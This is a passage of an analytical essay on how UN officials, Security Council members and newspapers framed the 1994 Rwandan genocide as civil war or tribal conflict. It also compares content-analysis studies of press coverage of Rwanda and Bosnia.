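General Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian, commanded UNAMIR's soldiers. Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, a Cameroonian diplomat, led the mission as the special representative of the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Both reported mainly to the peacekeeping department of the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. Kofi Annan headed the department, and his deputy, Iqbal Riza, handled Rwanda from day to day. Another official, Chinmaya Gharekhan, briefed the Security Council for Boutros-Ghali, who rarely attended.

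Warnings came in the months before April. Human Rights Watch records that in December 1993 the Rwandan rights group ARDHO reported attacks on Tutsi by people who declared that exterminating them "would be a good thing". On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled that an informant had told him of a plan to exterminate Tutsi and of a hidden store of weapons. Annan's department decided that UNAMIR's mandate did not allow a raid on the store. The United Nations (1999) inquiry, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, found that the department told neither Boutros-Ghali nor the Council about the cable.

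On 8 April, two days after the crash, Booh-Booh and Dallaire sent headquarters a cable that covered both the war and the organized killing. Much of it concerned supplies, since most units had only a day or two of drinking water. They also described a "very well planned, organized, deliberate and conducted campaign of terror", begun mainly by the Presidential Guard. They reported massacres of Tutsi, attacks on opposition leaders, and open fighting between the Guard and the RPF.

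According to Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility*, Booh-Booh played down the scale and organization of the killing while Dallaire pressed for immediate action, and the Secretariat usually gave the Council the more reassuring version. The joint cable does not fit this contrast well, at least for the first days. Dallaire also spent much of April seeking a ceasefire, and the Carlsson inquiry included him when it criticized that priority. Human Rights Watch says he was following instructions and thought a ceasefire was unattainable and less urgent than stopping the killing.

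Former officials compared memories at a 2014 conference, transcribed in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April*. Michael Barnett, a scholar who had worked at the American mission to the UN, said there was no record of the Secretariat passing on Dallaire's requests for reinforcements as clearly as he had made them. Gharekhan had kept telling the Council that Dallaire could not offer options because the situation was too chaotic. Sir David Hannay, the British ambassador, agreed that Dallaire's recommendations had not come through clearly. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, had known of Rwanda only from collecting stamps and said he had no idea what was happening there for the first week. Diplomats have a reason to blame their briefings, but several Council members had made the same complaint to the Carlsson inquiry fifteen years earlier.

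### How a ceasefire became the condition for staying

The UN had sent UNAMIR to help two parties carry out a peace agreement, and its officials continued to reason from that purpose. They saw restoring the ceasefire as the first task, because the fighting had broken it. They reasoned that if the two armies would not agree to a ceasefire, UNAMIR could not do the work it had come for, and its soldiers should leave rather than risk their lives for nothing. The officials treated the massacres only as another effect of the war, one that a ceasefire would presumably end.

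UN headquarters was considering withdrawal by 9 April. In a cable sent in Annan's name that day, Riza told Booh-Booh and Dallaire that UNAMIR could not carry out its mandate in these conditions and might have to withdraw. Another cable that day, quoted by the United Nations inquiry, allowed Dallaire to exceed the mandate if this was essential for evacuating foreigners, though not to fight except in self-defence. The UN made no such exception for Rwandans. On 11 April Belgian peacekeepers left a technical school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken shelter with them. Soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of those left behind.

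On 12 April Willy Claes, the Belgian foreign minister, told Boutros-Ghali that the Arusha peace plan was dead and that the UN should suspend the mission. He said 20,000 people had died despite UNAMIR's presence, and the next day Belgium's ambassador wrote to the Council about "widespread massacres". Belgium had lost ten soldiers and was withdrawing its troops, and its diplomats lobbied hard for everyone else to leave too. Kovanda suggested, in what he called an uncharitable reading, that they wanted to hide the fact that Belgium should not have left alone. Whatever their motive, the Belgian government was reporting the massacres while it pressed for withdrawal, so ignorance of them cannot explain its policy.

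The Council's larger members were also moving towards a much smaller force. In closed session on 12 April, the British set out four options, from a stronger mission to complete withdrawal, and thought leaving a few elements behind might be safest. The Spanish delegate warned that a force is easier to shrink than to expand again. *Inside the UN Security Council* (Dobbs 2014), a collection of declassified cables, describes one from the same day in which Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador, proposed evacuating most of UNAMIR and leaving a skeleton staff. The two armies held their first direct talks under UNAMIR's auspices on 15 April, so the plan to cut the force came before the failure of the ceasefire talks, which was later used to justify it.

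Boutros-Ghali wrote to the Council on 13 April that UNAMIR's work would become untenable unless someone replaced the Belgians. *Boutros-Ghali planning possible U.N. Rwanda pullout* (Goodman, 1994), a Reuters report, described Rwanda as a country in renewed civil war. On the same day, Nigeria presented a draft resolution for the Council's non-aligned countries to strengthen UNAMIR instead. Barnett noted that the Secretary-General's office had a chance to support the draft and said almost nothing.

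Riza gave the Council two options on 14 April, and both assumed a ceasefire. UNAMIR could stay on without the Belgians for about three weeks while the parties returned to the peace agreement, or it could shrink at once to a small political office with guards. On 15 April the American delegation, on instructions from Washington, said it would accept only a withdrawal. Albright disagreed with the instructions and had them changed by telephone, and the United States then accepted the smaller presence. That day the Council's president told the press that the "immediate priority in Rwanda" was a ceasefire between the government's army and the RPF, and did not mention the massacres.

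By 18 April, Riza and Annan's department thought no ceasefire was likely within days, so they proposed telling the Council to consider total withdrawal. Dallaire replied that at least 250 people should stay, because leaving would look like "deserting the sinking ship". He reported that Rwandans sheltering at the Hôtel des Mille Collines and in churches were in danger of massacre, but conceded that UNAMIR was giving them little beyond some security, food and medicine.

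Dallaire explained at the 2014 conference that the talks went nowhere because the RPF would not stop fighting until the government's forces stopped killing civilians, and those forces said they were too busy fighting the RPF to stop the killing. Seeking a ceasefire first therefore let the killers decide when anyone would help their victims. Hannay said he had grown uneasy about the calls for a ceasefire because people were being murdered on the government's side of the line and a ceasefire "would have merely legitimized that situation".

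### Three options and one vote

Boutros-Ghali's special report of 20 April, published by the United Nations (1994), was the main description of events that Council members had when they voted. He wrote that "unruly members of the Presidential Guard" had started the killing, that authority had then collapsed, and that the dead might number tens of thousands. He also wrote that the violence seemed to have political and ethnic dimensions, but the words Hutu and Tutsi do not appear in the report. Twelve days earlier, Booh-Booh and Dallaire had called the same killing well planned and deliberate, whereas "unruly" suggests that nobody controlled the soldiers.

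Boutros-Ghali set out three alternatives:

- **Reinforce UNAMIR massively.** Several thousand more soldiers, perhaps with powers of enforcement under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, would force the two armies into a ceasefire and try to restore order and end the killing.
- **Cut it to about 270 people.** Dallaire would stay with a small group, for two weeks or longer, to mediate between the armies and help relief work where possible.
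- **Withdraw completely.** Boutros-Ghali did not favour this and warned that the cost in lives could be very severe.

Even the strongest alternative was mainly a plan to stop the war. It required an army able to coerce two other armies, so it looked very expensive and dangerous. None of the alternatives focused on guarding civilians where they had already gathered, whether or not the armies kept fighting.

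According to the record of the UN Security Council's *3368th Meeting* (1994), Roble Olhaye, the ambassador of Djibouti, argued for an option between the first two alternatives, in which both sides would agree not to attack places of refuge. He saw more need to protect innocent civilians than to coerce the combatants. He also called the crisis a manifestation of "long-ingrained ethnic tensions", so belief in an old enmity did not stop him from asking for protection. But his plan depended on the killers' consent, and he settled for the second alternative.

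The Nigerian delegate also supported it, "although reluctantly". He said that nobody could raise a large force immediately and that he was not sure enforcement would work. He too told the Council that UNAMIR's operation was in grave jeopardy without a ceasefire. Nigeria had argued most strongly for a bigger mission, but its delegate was still largely using the language of civil war.

Rwanda held a seat on the Council that year, and its ambassador, Jean-Damascène Bizimana, spoke for the interim government whose forces were carrying out the genocide. He blamed the RPF for a wave of massacres and asked the Council to press it to accept a ceasefire. He also wanted more peacekeepers and had visited Boutros-Ghali two days earlier to ask for them. His request complicates the common view that a bigger UN force was the obvious remedy. A large force sent to separate two armies might have halted the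 RPF, whose advance eventually ended the genocide. Much would have depended on whether the force's commanders thought their job was to police a truce or to protect Tutsi.

The Council voted unanimously for the second alternative. Its *Draft resolution* (UN Security Council, 1994), which became Resolution 912, gave UNAMIR three tasks: to mediate a ceasefire, to help relief work resume, and to "monitor and report on" events, including the safety of civilians who had sought refuge with the mission. Members condemned "mindless violence and carnage" without saying who was responsible. The Reuters report *UN Council considering cutting Rwanda peacekeepers* (Leopold, 1994) said they expected to review the cut early if a ceasefire took hold in the civil war. Under that plan, more soldiers would arrive after the armies stopped fighting.

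The participants still disagree about where the number 270 came from. Hannay maintained that the Council had only recognised the departure of the Belgian and Bangladeshi contingents. But UNAMIR still had 1,705 soldiers and military observers on 20 April, and General Henry Anyidoho of Ghana pointed out that his country's 800 soldiers had shown no wish to leave. Dallaire said the Secretary-General had imposed the figure on him. Colin Keating of New Zealand, who presided over the Council that month, said it was the only figure the American delegation would accept. He accepted it because he knew privately that the Ghanaians meant to stay, and some of them did.

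If Keating is right, the ceasefire argument did not determine how many soldiers remained. American officials had other reasons to want a small mission. American soldiers had died in Somalia in October 1993, and the White House was drafting strict conditions for supporting any UN peacekeeping. Prudence Bushnell, then a senior official in the State Department's Africa bureau, told the conference that her bureau had never wanted a mission in Rwanda. She said the crash and the Belgian withdrawal gave it "the excuse we needed to pull the plug". This was the frankest admission anyone at the conference made in support of the rationalization hypothesis, and it concerns the government with the most influence over the vote.

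Calling the killing a civil war could serve as an excuse only if others believed it. Oman had little at stake in Rwanda, and Kovanda remembered its ambassador as an honest man who kept asking for a ceasefire as if that would also end the murder of civilians. It seems likely that the ambassador believed what he had heard, and that the Americans avoided an argument they might otherwise have had with several such members because the killing was described as civil war.

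### Telling a war from a massacre

Gambari, the Nigerian ambassador, and Kovanda told the Council on 25 April that the fighting between armies at the front was distinct from the killing of civilians behind it. Kovanda later said that Council members had kept returning to the ceasefire because they did not distinguish between the two.

Several observations could have separated them at the time.

| What to observe | What a war between two armies would lead one to expect | What was happening in Rwanda |
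|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Armies fight, and civilians die during or after the battle | The Presidential Guard set up roadblocks within an hour of the crash and murdered politicians the next morning, before the RPF resumed the war late that day |
| Place | Most civilians die near the front | Large-scale killing began in Butare, in the south, around 20 April, while RPF forces were coming from the north |
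| Roadblocks | Soldiers look for weapons and enemy fighters | Soldiers and militiamen checked identity cards, which stated each person's ethnicity |
| Lists of names | Soldiers hunt enemy commanders and spies | Soldiers went to the homes of opposition politicians; in February a UNAMIR intelligence officer had named two of them as targets of a murder plot |
| Victims | Many carry weapons or are caught in crossfire | Unarmed families died in homes, schools and churches |
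| Instructions | Commanders direct troops against an enemy force | The radio station RTLM told listeners to put up barriers and named people for them to find |

No single line of the table is conclusive. Armies at war also put up roadblocks, and the government could say it was looking for infiltrators. The murder of the prime minister might have been part of a coup, although Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, who seemed to be in charge, had assured Dallaire a few hours earlier that no coup had taken place. Hutu politicians were prominent among the first victims, so an observer on 7 April might reasonably have thought the violence was political rather than ethnic. But according to Human Rights Watch, the killing of Hutu opponents fell off markedly after the first days, while the killing of Tutsi spread.

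The strongest evidence that the killing was more than civil war is where it happened and how killers used identity cards to choose victims. A truce between two armies does not protect people who are killed far from any front because their cards identify them as Tutsi. An observer who asked what a ceasefire would change for a family in Butare would have seen the problem with the Security Council's priorities. But the observer would also have needed to know roughly where the front was, and in the first week many diplomats in New York did not.

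The facts were available, though not to everyone. The 8 April cable described the planning and the massacres of Tutsi, and on 13 April the RPF publicly called the killing genocide. The RPF was fighting in the war and had an interest in using that word. Before the crash, it had preferred to call its quarrel with the government political, to avoid looking like an ethnic party. The Carlsson inquiry thought this framing might have affected how outsiders analysed the violence, but did not accept it as an excuse.

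Kovanda offered a less political explanation of the confusion. Genocide is among the most extreme events diplomats deal with, he said, and people who had never encountered one did not think of it. His friend the Argentine ambassador spoke in good faith of a humanitarian catastrophe. It is reasonable to try a common explanation for an ambiguous event before a rare one, but by the third week the common explanation was failing every test in the table.

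### The challenge in the Council and the statement of 30 April

On 25 April Médecins Sans Frontières, whose staff had been working in Rwanda, told Council members that government forces were carrying out "a clear policy of genocide". Dobbs reports that the briefing made a deep impression on Keating. Kovanda cabled Prague that a "clear genocide" was taking place, and compared the ceasefire talks to "persuading Hitler to reach a ceasefire with the Jews". The comparison was harsh, but it identified the fault in the policy exactly, because the civilians chosen for extermination had no army that could cease fire.

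Hannay did not change his position when the description changed. In mid-April he had called protecting civilians "simply not achievable" with the UN's resources, and on 26 April he reported to London that there was no point in making promises the UN could not keep. His objection was that the UN lacked the means, which would have applied to a genocide as much as to a civil war. He was partly right, because no government had offered the troops.

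On 28 April Nigeria's ambassador, Ibrahim Gambari, told the Security Council that it was paying too much attention to the ceasefire talks and too little to the massacres. The Czech ambassador, Karel Kovanda, presented a draft statement that used the word "genocide". On 29 April Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider Resolution 912, which he said gave UNAMIR no power to stop the massacres. He now wrote that some 200,000 people had died, and he asked members to consider "forceful action". The Carlsson inquiry judged that he had stopped treating the UN as a neutral mediator in a civil war.

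On 30 April, Security Council members agreed on a statement that the killings had taken place "especially" in areas controlled by supporters of the interim government. This timid wording ended three weeks of treating the two sides alike. The members also repeated the definition of genocide from the 1948 Genocide Convention almost word for word, but left out the word "genocide".

American officials also avoided the word "genocide", but they do not seem to have removed it that day. Hannay reported that Bizimana had persuaded other members of the non-aligned movement (NAM) to block it. A handwritten note on Keating's draft reads "Rwanda/NAM wouldn't allow the term genocide". So members of the group that had asked for a stronger UNAMIR helped the interim government keep its crime from being called genocide. Some may have doubted the charge and others may have been supporting a fellow member,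 but the cables do not establish their motives.

### A better description and very few soldiers

The change of description affected what UN officials proposed. On 6 May Booh-Booh sent headquarters a plan under which a new force would first stop the killing and then work for a ceasefire, the reverse of April's order. Three days later the Secretariat gave the Council an informal paper in which the aim of stopping the killing of innocent civilians had become ensuring "safe conditions for displaced and other persons in need". The Secretariat asked for 5,500 soldiers but ruled out enforcement.

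The Security Council's position changed less. Gharekhan reported on 3 May that no delegation supported forceful action and that all of them wanted both Rwandan parties to agree to whatever the UN did. Gambari, who took over as president in May, warned his colleagues that the Council could become a laughing stock. The Americans suggested a protective zone along Rwanda's border instead of a force in Kigali. Hannay later called that absurd, because the people who needed protection were inside the country. When members discussed the final text, the United States again sought to require the parties' consent. That condition suits a peacekeeping force between two armies, but during a genocide it means getting the perpetrators' permission to intervene.

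The RPF, whose own people were being killed, also opposed sending a new force. It correctly called the killing genocide but used that description to argue against intervention, declaring in late April that a force would serve no purpose because "the genocide is almost completed". Human Rights Watch estimates that about 100,000 Tutsi were then still alive and awaiting rescue. RPF leaders expected to win and feared that foreign troops would get in their way, as Dallaire also recalled.

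On 17 May the Council passed Resolution 918, which authorised a force of up to 5,500, but by 25 July UNAMIR had only about 550 soldiers. Some African governments had offered troops if others would equip and pay for them, and the equipment came slowly. Boutros-Ghali told the Council at the end of May that there was "little doubt" that the killing was genocide. Members approved his plans on 8 June, but changed "genocide" to "acts of genocide" after China objected. On 14 July, with the RPF days from victory, the Council again demanded an immediate ceasefire and a return to the Arusha agreement.

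Officials stopped describing the killing as civil war and rewrote the mandate within eighteen days, but still sent almost no troops. This counts against the idea that the description was the main obstacle. It is an imperfect test, though, because by the time the Council corrected itself, the RPF controlled much of the country, hundreds of thousands of people were dead, and a rescue looked harder and less useful than it would have in the second week of April. Whether troops could have stopped the killing at that point is a separate dispute.

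### Mistake or motive

The United Nations' Carlsson inquiry called the persistent attempts to treat the crisis as a broken ceasefire "a costly error of judgment" by the Secretariat, UNAMIR's leaders and the Council together. That finding treats the description as a mistaken belief. But the inquiry also found that some states were reluctant to say "genocide" because they lacked the will to act, which makes their choice of words a result of the policy. It named the lack of resources and will as the overriding failure.

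Human Rights Watch concluded that American, Belgian and French policymakers knew from the first hours that killers were choosing Tutsi because they were Tutsi. A number of the Security Council's non-permanent members told the inquiry that information from non-governmental organisations had been key to their understanding that this was genocide. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different governments.

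The Secretariat is the hardest case to classify. Its officials had read the January warning and the cable of 8 April, so they did not lack facts. They also believed, with good reason, that the Council would not support a bigger force. Adelman and Suhrke (1996), in *Early Warning and Conflict Management*, part of an international evaluation of the response, judged that Boutros-Ghali misread the nature of the conflict, and that some of the people involved were disposed to deny that genocide was possible because admitting it might have forced them to change course. Denial was easier because officials had come to see two parties to an agreement after the success at Arusha, and had seen in the failure in Somalia what could happen to peacekeepers who took on armed men. An official in this position could write of unruly soldiers without lying, but he would need very strong evidence of a plan before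 he gave up the only policy he thought he could get.

### France and the ethnic majority

France had supported Habyarimana's government with arms and soldiers since the RPF invaded in 1990. According to Human Rights Watch, some French and Belgian policymakers assumed that an ethnic majority was necessarily a democratic one. On that view, a Hutu government was legitimate largely because Hutu were the majority, and an RPF victory would bring minority rule. These policymakers held back from condemning the genocide because doing so might help the RPF. An adviser to President François Mitterrand also suggested that brutal slaughter was a usual practice among Africans.

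In public, French diplomats described the violence as a conflict between two parties. After the vote on 21 April, the French delegate said that no military solution was possible and hoped that the Rwandans would "come to their senses". On 27 April, senior French officials in Paris received representatives of the interim government, including the effective head of Rwanda's most virulently anti-Tutsi party.

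In March 2021 a commission of historians led by Vincent Duclert, which President Emmanuel Macron had appointed and given access to state archives, reported on France's role. It found that Mitterrand and the officials around him saw Rwanda in ethnic terms, with the Hutu as a friendly majority and the RPF as a foreign, "Ugandan-Tutsi" enemy. According to the commission, this view blinded them to the preparations for genocide by the government they were supporting, and they were slow to break with that government once the killing began. The commission held France heavily and overwhelmingly responsible, but found no evidence that French leaders had wanted to take part in the genocide. It treated the ethnic view as a real belief that guided policy. Since that policy was to support one side, France is a poor example of a description that merely kept a government from intervening.

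In late June, the Security Council approved a French operation by ten votes with five abstentions, and about 2,500 well-equipped soldiers arrived quickly. Human Rights Watch credits them with saving 15,000 to 17,000 lives. It also reports that some of the soldiers were slow to help Tutsi survivors at Bisesero, in the western hills, apparently because they believed Rwandan officials' claims that the Tutsi there were RPF infiltrators.

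## What counts of press coverage show

Voters in Europe and America learned about Bosnia and Rwanda from newspapers and television. If misleading descriptions weakened the demand for action, they should appear often in the news. Quotations alone cannot show how often, because newspapers printed almost every possible description of both wars, so several researchers have tried to count the misleading ones.

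### How coding rules decide the result

In a content analysis, a researcher chooses outlets and dates, collects the items on the subject, writes rules for deciding which frame an item contains, codes each item by those rules, and counts the results. In careful studies, two people code the same items separately and compare results. *“Ad hoc policy decisions” in the news*, a study of Sri Lankan reporting on a pesticide ban, used two coders in this way for 69 percent of its English-language articles. It also used Entman's scheme to record separately what each article presented as the problem, the cause and the solution. Much of the counting for Bosnia and Rwanda is simpler and covers particular words or one frame at a time.

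The coding rules can decide the result. The Reuters dispatch of 8 April 1994 opened with rival tribes and renewed civil war, and later cited residents who said soldiers were searching houses for Tutsi. A coder who records every frame in an article will mark it as ethnic conflict, civil war and organized killing. A coder who reads only the headline and first sentence, or one who requires the word "genocide", will miss the organized killing. Given a thousand such articles, the first coder could report that the press described organized killing from the start, and the other two that it failed to do so.

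The counts also depend on the dates sampled. A sample from August 1992, when pictures of Serb-run camps appeared, will look very different from one from April 1993, when Croats and Bosniaks were fighting each other.

### Eight newspapers and two wars

In *A concern for humanity?* (International Politics, 2016), Patrick compared coverage of Rwanda and Bosnia in four American newspapers (The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post and the Chicago Tribune) and four British ones (The Times, The Guardian, The Daily Telegraph and The Independent, with their Sunday equivalents). Early trials with electronic databases missed relevant articles, so Patrick went through 1,824 newspaper issues on microfilm. The Rwandan sample covers 114 days, from 7 April to 29 July 1994, spanning the genocide and the two weeks after it. The Bosnian sample also covers 114 days, divided into four periods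 between 1992 and 1995.

| | Bosnia | Rwanda | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 3,028 | 1,233 | 2.5 |
| Editorials | 183 | 54 | 3.4 |
| Comment pieces | 383 | 70 | 5.5 |
| Readers' letters | 454 | 61 | 7.4 |
| All items | 4,048 | 1,418 | 2.9 |

The papers reported on Rwanda fairly steadily but argued about it much less than about Bosnia. The last ratio suggests that few people were writing to demand anything, though it reflects editors' choices about which letters to print as well as readers' interest.

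Patrick compares the coverage with death tolls of 800,000 in three months for Rwanda and 200,000 in three years for Bosnia, and concludes that people died 48 times as fast in Rwanda. The Bosnian figure is an old estimate, nearly double the tribunal demographers' figure of 104,732. Over the war's roughly 43 months, that is about 2,400 deaths a month. In Rwanda, between half a million and two-thirds of a million Tutsi died in 100 days, which is 150,000 to 200,000 a month, or roughly 60 to 85 times the Bosnian rate. The correction strengthens Patrick's argument that the number of dead does not determine the amount of coverage.

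The comparison of volume is less reliable, because the Rwandan sample is continuous, whereas Patrick selected the Bosnian periods. One of these, 1 to 28 August 1992, was when the camps became news, and it supplied 857 of the 3,028 articles. On the other sampled days, the papers still averaged about 25 articles a day on Bosnia, against 11 on Rwanda. But if the other periods also contained major events, the ratio overstates the difference in an ordinary week.

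The timing of the Rwandan coverage is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on a comparison with Bosnia. The eight papers published 157 articles in the first twelve days, while foreigners were leaving the country, and only 92 in the next twelve, when the killing was most intense and the Security Council voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers. A letter printed on 14 April had predicted that attention would collapse once the Europeans were out. Coverage peaked in late July, with 270 articles in fifteen days, when large numbers of refugees were crossing the border. Articles were often poorly placed as well. Because a comedian's horse had won the Grand National, the Independent on Sunday of 10 April reported 8,000 dead in Kigali in a corner of its front page.

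Patrick judged how the papers described the violence by reading them, not by counting. He found that ancient hatreds were a dominant frame for Bosnia throughout the war, and quotes a 1992 writer who thought most Bosnians "would love to slit each other's throats". Several papers also stressed the equal guilt of all sides. In Rwanda, reporters wrote of an "orgy of violence" and a "free-for-all", and one early report described a three-sided tribal war. The examples come from many papers, but Patrick does not say how many of the 4,048 items on Bosnia contained the frame. His material also shows that the Second World War was a powerful competing frame. In August 1992, the month with the most coverage, comment pieces about the camps nearly always mentioned it.

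Patrick also noticed that talk of ancient hatreds was far more common among commentators who opposed intervention, although some cautious supporters used it too. As with governments, the description may have shaped their position or only justified it.

### The dispute over Bosnia

Kent's book on the British coverage, *Framing War and Genocide* (2006), went much further than Patrick. Kent found a "Balkanist" frame in "every single report". In this frame, hatred between three peoples causes the war, and the Bosnian and Serbian forces are moral equals. Hammond explains in *When Frames Collide* that Kent reached that total by counting any mention of "the Serbs", "the Croats" or "the Muslims" as a sign of the frame. Kent thought reporters should have written "Serb Bosnians" and "Croat Bosnians", to emphasize what people had in common. Hammond replies that reporters could hardly have avoided the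 usual names, that many of these people rejected the Bosnian state, and that saying the British fought the Germans does not mean blaming the Second World War on ethnicity.

Hammond is right about Kent's rule, because a test that every report passes cannot distinguish a report that blames old hatreds from one that blames Milošević. Kent's worry has some merit, since a sentence in which "the Serbs" shell Sarajevo leaves out the Serbs who lived in the city and were under fire with everyone else. But to find out whether such wording mattered, a researcher would have to compare reports that name a people with reports that name an army or a leader, and Kent's rule puts them all in one group. Kent also found a Serbian-aggression frame in "many but by no means all reports", without saying how many, and argued that it too implied that the peoples could not live together. If a report that blames one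 side counts as support for the frame that blames everybody, no article could count against the thesis.

Hammond's own evidence has two parts. One is a set of quotations from April 1992, the first month of the war. A Guardian editorial called Bosnia an innocent victim of Serbian malevolence, The Independent said the Serbs had started the fighting, and The Times described the Serb offensive as the invasion of an independent country. Reporters wrote of conquest and a land grab, and relayed the views of American, German and British officials who mainly blamed Belgrade.

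The other part is a count of 999 articles from The Guardian, The Independent, The Times and the Daily Mail. They come from four periods of four weeks each, one every spring from 1992 to 1994 and one around the Dayton agreement in November 1995. Of the 162 articles that mentioned ethnic cleansing, 116 named Serbs as the perpetrators, 25 named Croats, 8 named Bosnian Muslims and 13 named nobody. Of the 41 that mentioned genocide, 37 named Serbs and four named nobody. Journalists wrote of a Serb "policy", "plan" or "campaign", but more often described expulsions by Croats and Muslims as a "frenzy" or "tit-for-tat".

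These figures show that the four papers did not apply the two terms even-handedly, but not that the ethnic-war frame was rare. More than 800 of the 999 articles never mentioned ethnic cleansing, and the count does not measure how those articles explained the war. An article can also report that Serbs are doing most of the cleansing and still call the war an old feud.

Hammond's figures also leave a gap early in the war. Kent's claim was mainly about the opening months, when he thought ethnic hatred was the dominant explanation. Of the 560 items in these papers that used the phrase "ethnic cleansing" in 1992, only one, a letter to the editor, appeared before 14 May, so hardly any of the 162 articles can have come from the April 1992 sample. For that month Hammond has to rely on chosen examples, which is the fault he finds in Kent. Still, three editorials are good evidence of where three newspapers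 stood, and they refute the claim that every report treated the sides as equals.

Serbs were the named perpetrators in 72 percent of the articles that mentioned ethnic cleansing, while the CIA later attributed at least 90 percent of it to Serb forces. The sampling and counting may explain some of this difference, so it isn't clear evidence that the papers were too balanced. One of the samples fell in April 1993, when Croats and Muslims were killing each other's civilians around Vitez, and an article about ten expelled families counts the same as an article about ten thousand. The papers also wrongly played down the expulsion of Serbs. When Croatia drove more than 200,000 Serbs out of the Krajina region in August 1995, British journalists were reluctant to call it ethnic cleansing, and a Guardian writer thought the attack was "to be welcomed".

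Hammond and Patrick both read The Times, The Guardian and The Independent but formed nearly opposite impressions. This may be partly because Hammond's examples from 1992 are editorials and news reports, while many of Patrick's come from commentators. From the first month, British readers could probably find an accurate account of who was doing most of the killing, alongside much writing about ancient hatreds. Neither researcher counted articles using a rule that selected all those blaming old hatreds and no others, so the proportions remain unknown.

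Robinson, in *News media coverage 5–9 February 1994*, found that American television reports on the shelling of the Sarajevo market mostly encouraged empathy with the victims. Some criticized the Clinton administration for repeatedly failing to act, and they implicitly pushed for a response.

### When "tribal" explanations of Rwanda gave way

Myers, Klak and Koehl compared American newspaper coverage of Rwanda and Bosnia in *The Inscription of Difference* (1996). They argued that the insistence on tribes made Rwanda "both exotic and comfortably distant" for American readers, according to Chambers and Wahutu's *African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi* (2024). The claim about distance is an inference from what the newspapers printed, because coverage alone does not show what readers felt.

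The tribal explanation did not last. *Background To Genocide* (1995), an article written soon afterwards for specialists on Africa, noted that at least some journalists had come to recognise a planned genocide. A master's thesis, *The Discursive Impact of Transnational Advocacy Networks* (Del Toro, 2009), makes it possible to date the change. It examined 542 articles and photographs from The Guardian, The Washington Post and The New York Times. The first three rows below give the number of headlines that mentioned killing or death, out of all items on Rwanda, and the last three give the number of articles that used the word "genocide".

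| | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in headline: Guardian | 13 of 28 | 17 of 42 | 8 of 33 | 6 of 60 |
| Deaths in headline: Washington Post | 12 of 34 | 10 of 37 | 7 of 28 | 5 of 64 |
| Deaths in headline: New York Times | 9 of 43 | 7 of 56 | 9 of 41 | 4 of 76 |
| "Genocide": Guardian | 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| "Genocide": Washington Post | 5 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| "Genocide": New York Times | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

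The Guardian and The Washington Post used the word "genocide" more often as the killing in Rwanda disappeared from their headlines. By July most of the headlines were about refugees, who were the subject of 20 of the Post's 23 front-page stories on Rwanda that month.

The three papers changed their explanations at different speeds, and the Washington Post was the quickest. On 10 April it cited Rwandan opposition parties, who said that hard-liners were using the president's death as a pretext to hunt down opponents and especially Tutsi. On 17 April, four days before the Security Council voted to cut UNAMIR, it printed an article by Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch and blamed politics rather than tribalism in the headline.

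The New York Times reported on 9 April that "rival tribal factions" were fighting street battles, and for about a week it attributed most of the deaths to fighting. It quoted Des Forges on 17 April and printed a letter from Human Rights Watch on 20 April. On 18 May one of its reporters stated as fact, without citing anyone, that the army had systematically massacred Tutsi and moderate Hutu. The Guardian put "Thousands Massacred in Rwanda" on its front page on 9 April but then hardly explained why people were dying. On 26 April it published its first full account of how local officials, police and militias organized the killing.

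Del Toro also listed who offered explanations other than tribal hatred in April and May. Human rights and relief organisations supplied about half of these explanations in each newspaper, and Del Toro concludes that Human Rights Watch in particular made the press aware that the killing was planned. The sequence fits that conclusion. But reporters usually attribute a disputed claim to somebody even when they have seen the evidence themselves, so the lists show whom the newspapers quoted first but are weaker evidence of who changed the reporters' minds.

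The political scientist Alan Kuperman, whose work Del Toro summarises, found other errors that had little to do with tribes. News organisations reported in mid-April that the violence was easing when it was growing, gave death tolls that were far too low, and wrote almost entirely about Kigali. Kuperman also found that The Guardian stopped its coverage for seven days after 18 April, yet Del Toro's sample includes Guardian items from 20 and 23 April. Perhaps Kuperman counted only dispatches from the paper's own correspondents in the region, in which case the result again depends on the rule for what to count.

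The explanation offered in place of tribal hatred could also be a cultural stereotype. *Framing post-Cold War conflicts*, Hammond's book on media and intervention, criticises accounts that stress a Hutu habit of deferring to authority and say little about the civil war. Such accounts describe leaders giving orders, but tend to portray the Hutu refugees entirely negatively.

Researchers have studied American television less than newspapers. Young (2026), in *Framing Tragedy*, examined the terms that reporters and anchors used on the evening network news and judged the coverage racialized and exoticized. *Inspecting African Bodies* argues that the networks wanted a story of one tribe against another but could not decide which tribe the audience should support, so they gave the genocide far less coverage than the later refugee movements.

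### Kenyan, Nigerian and South African newspapers

Three African newspapers also described the killing in Rwanda more often as civil war or ethnic conflict than as genocide, which suggests that Western prejudice does not fully explain such descriptions. To test that explanation, Chambers and Wahutu studied 96 articles published between 6 April and 9 May 1994 in Kenya's Daily Nation, Nigeria's Guardian and South Africa's Sowetan. About 60 percent used a civil-war frame, 48 percent an ethnic-conflict frame and 4 percent a genocide frame. An article could contain several frames, so the figures add up to more than 100 percent.

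African journalists wrote 44 of the articles, and news agencies and Western reporters wrote the rest. Judging from the published percentages, about half of each group's articles used the ethnic frame. Only one article by an African journalist used the genocide frame, compared with three from the other group. But writers could use the ethnic frame for different purposes. Kenyan and Nigerian writers often traced ethnic division to colonial rule, and the Daily Nation argued that judging all Africa by Rwanda would be as unfair as condemning Europe for the Holocaust and Yugoslavia.

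The sample is lopsided. Roughly three-quarters of the articles came from the Daily Nation and only a handful from The Sowetan, at a time when South Africa was holding its first democratic election. The coding rule also lowers the genocide figure, because an article had to refer specifically to genocide to be counted. A report of soldiers killing Tutsi whose names were on lists would not qualify unless it used the word. The share of articles that described organized killing must therefore be at least 4 percent and could be much higher.

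Chambers and Wahutu planned to code 21 broadcasts by the radio station RTLM in the same way, but the scheme did not work. Speakers called killing "work" and used "Inkotanyi" for both RPF fighters and Tutsi civilians, so a sentence about fighting the Inkotanyi could describe a war or an extermination. The station often presented the killing as the defence of the country in a civil war. The frame that foreign reporters used most often was therefore one that the organizers of the genocide were also promoting.

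### What the reporters remember

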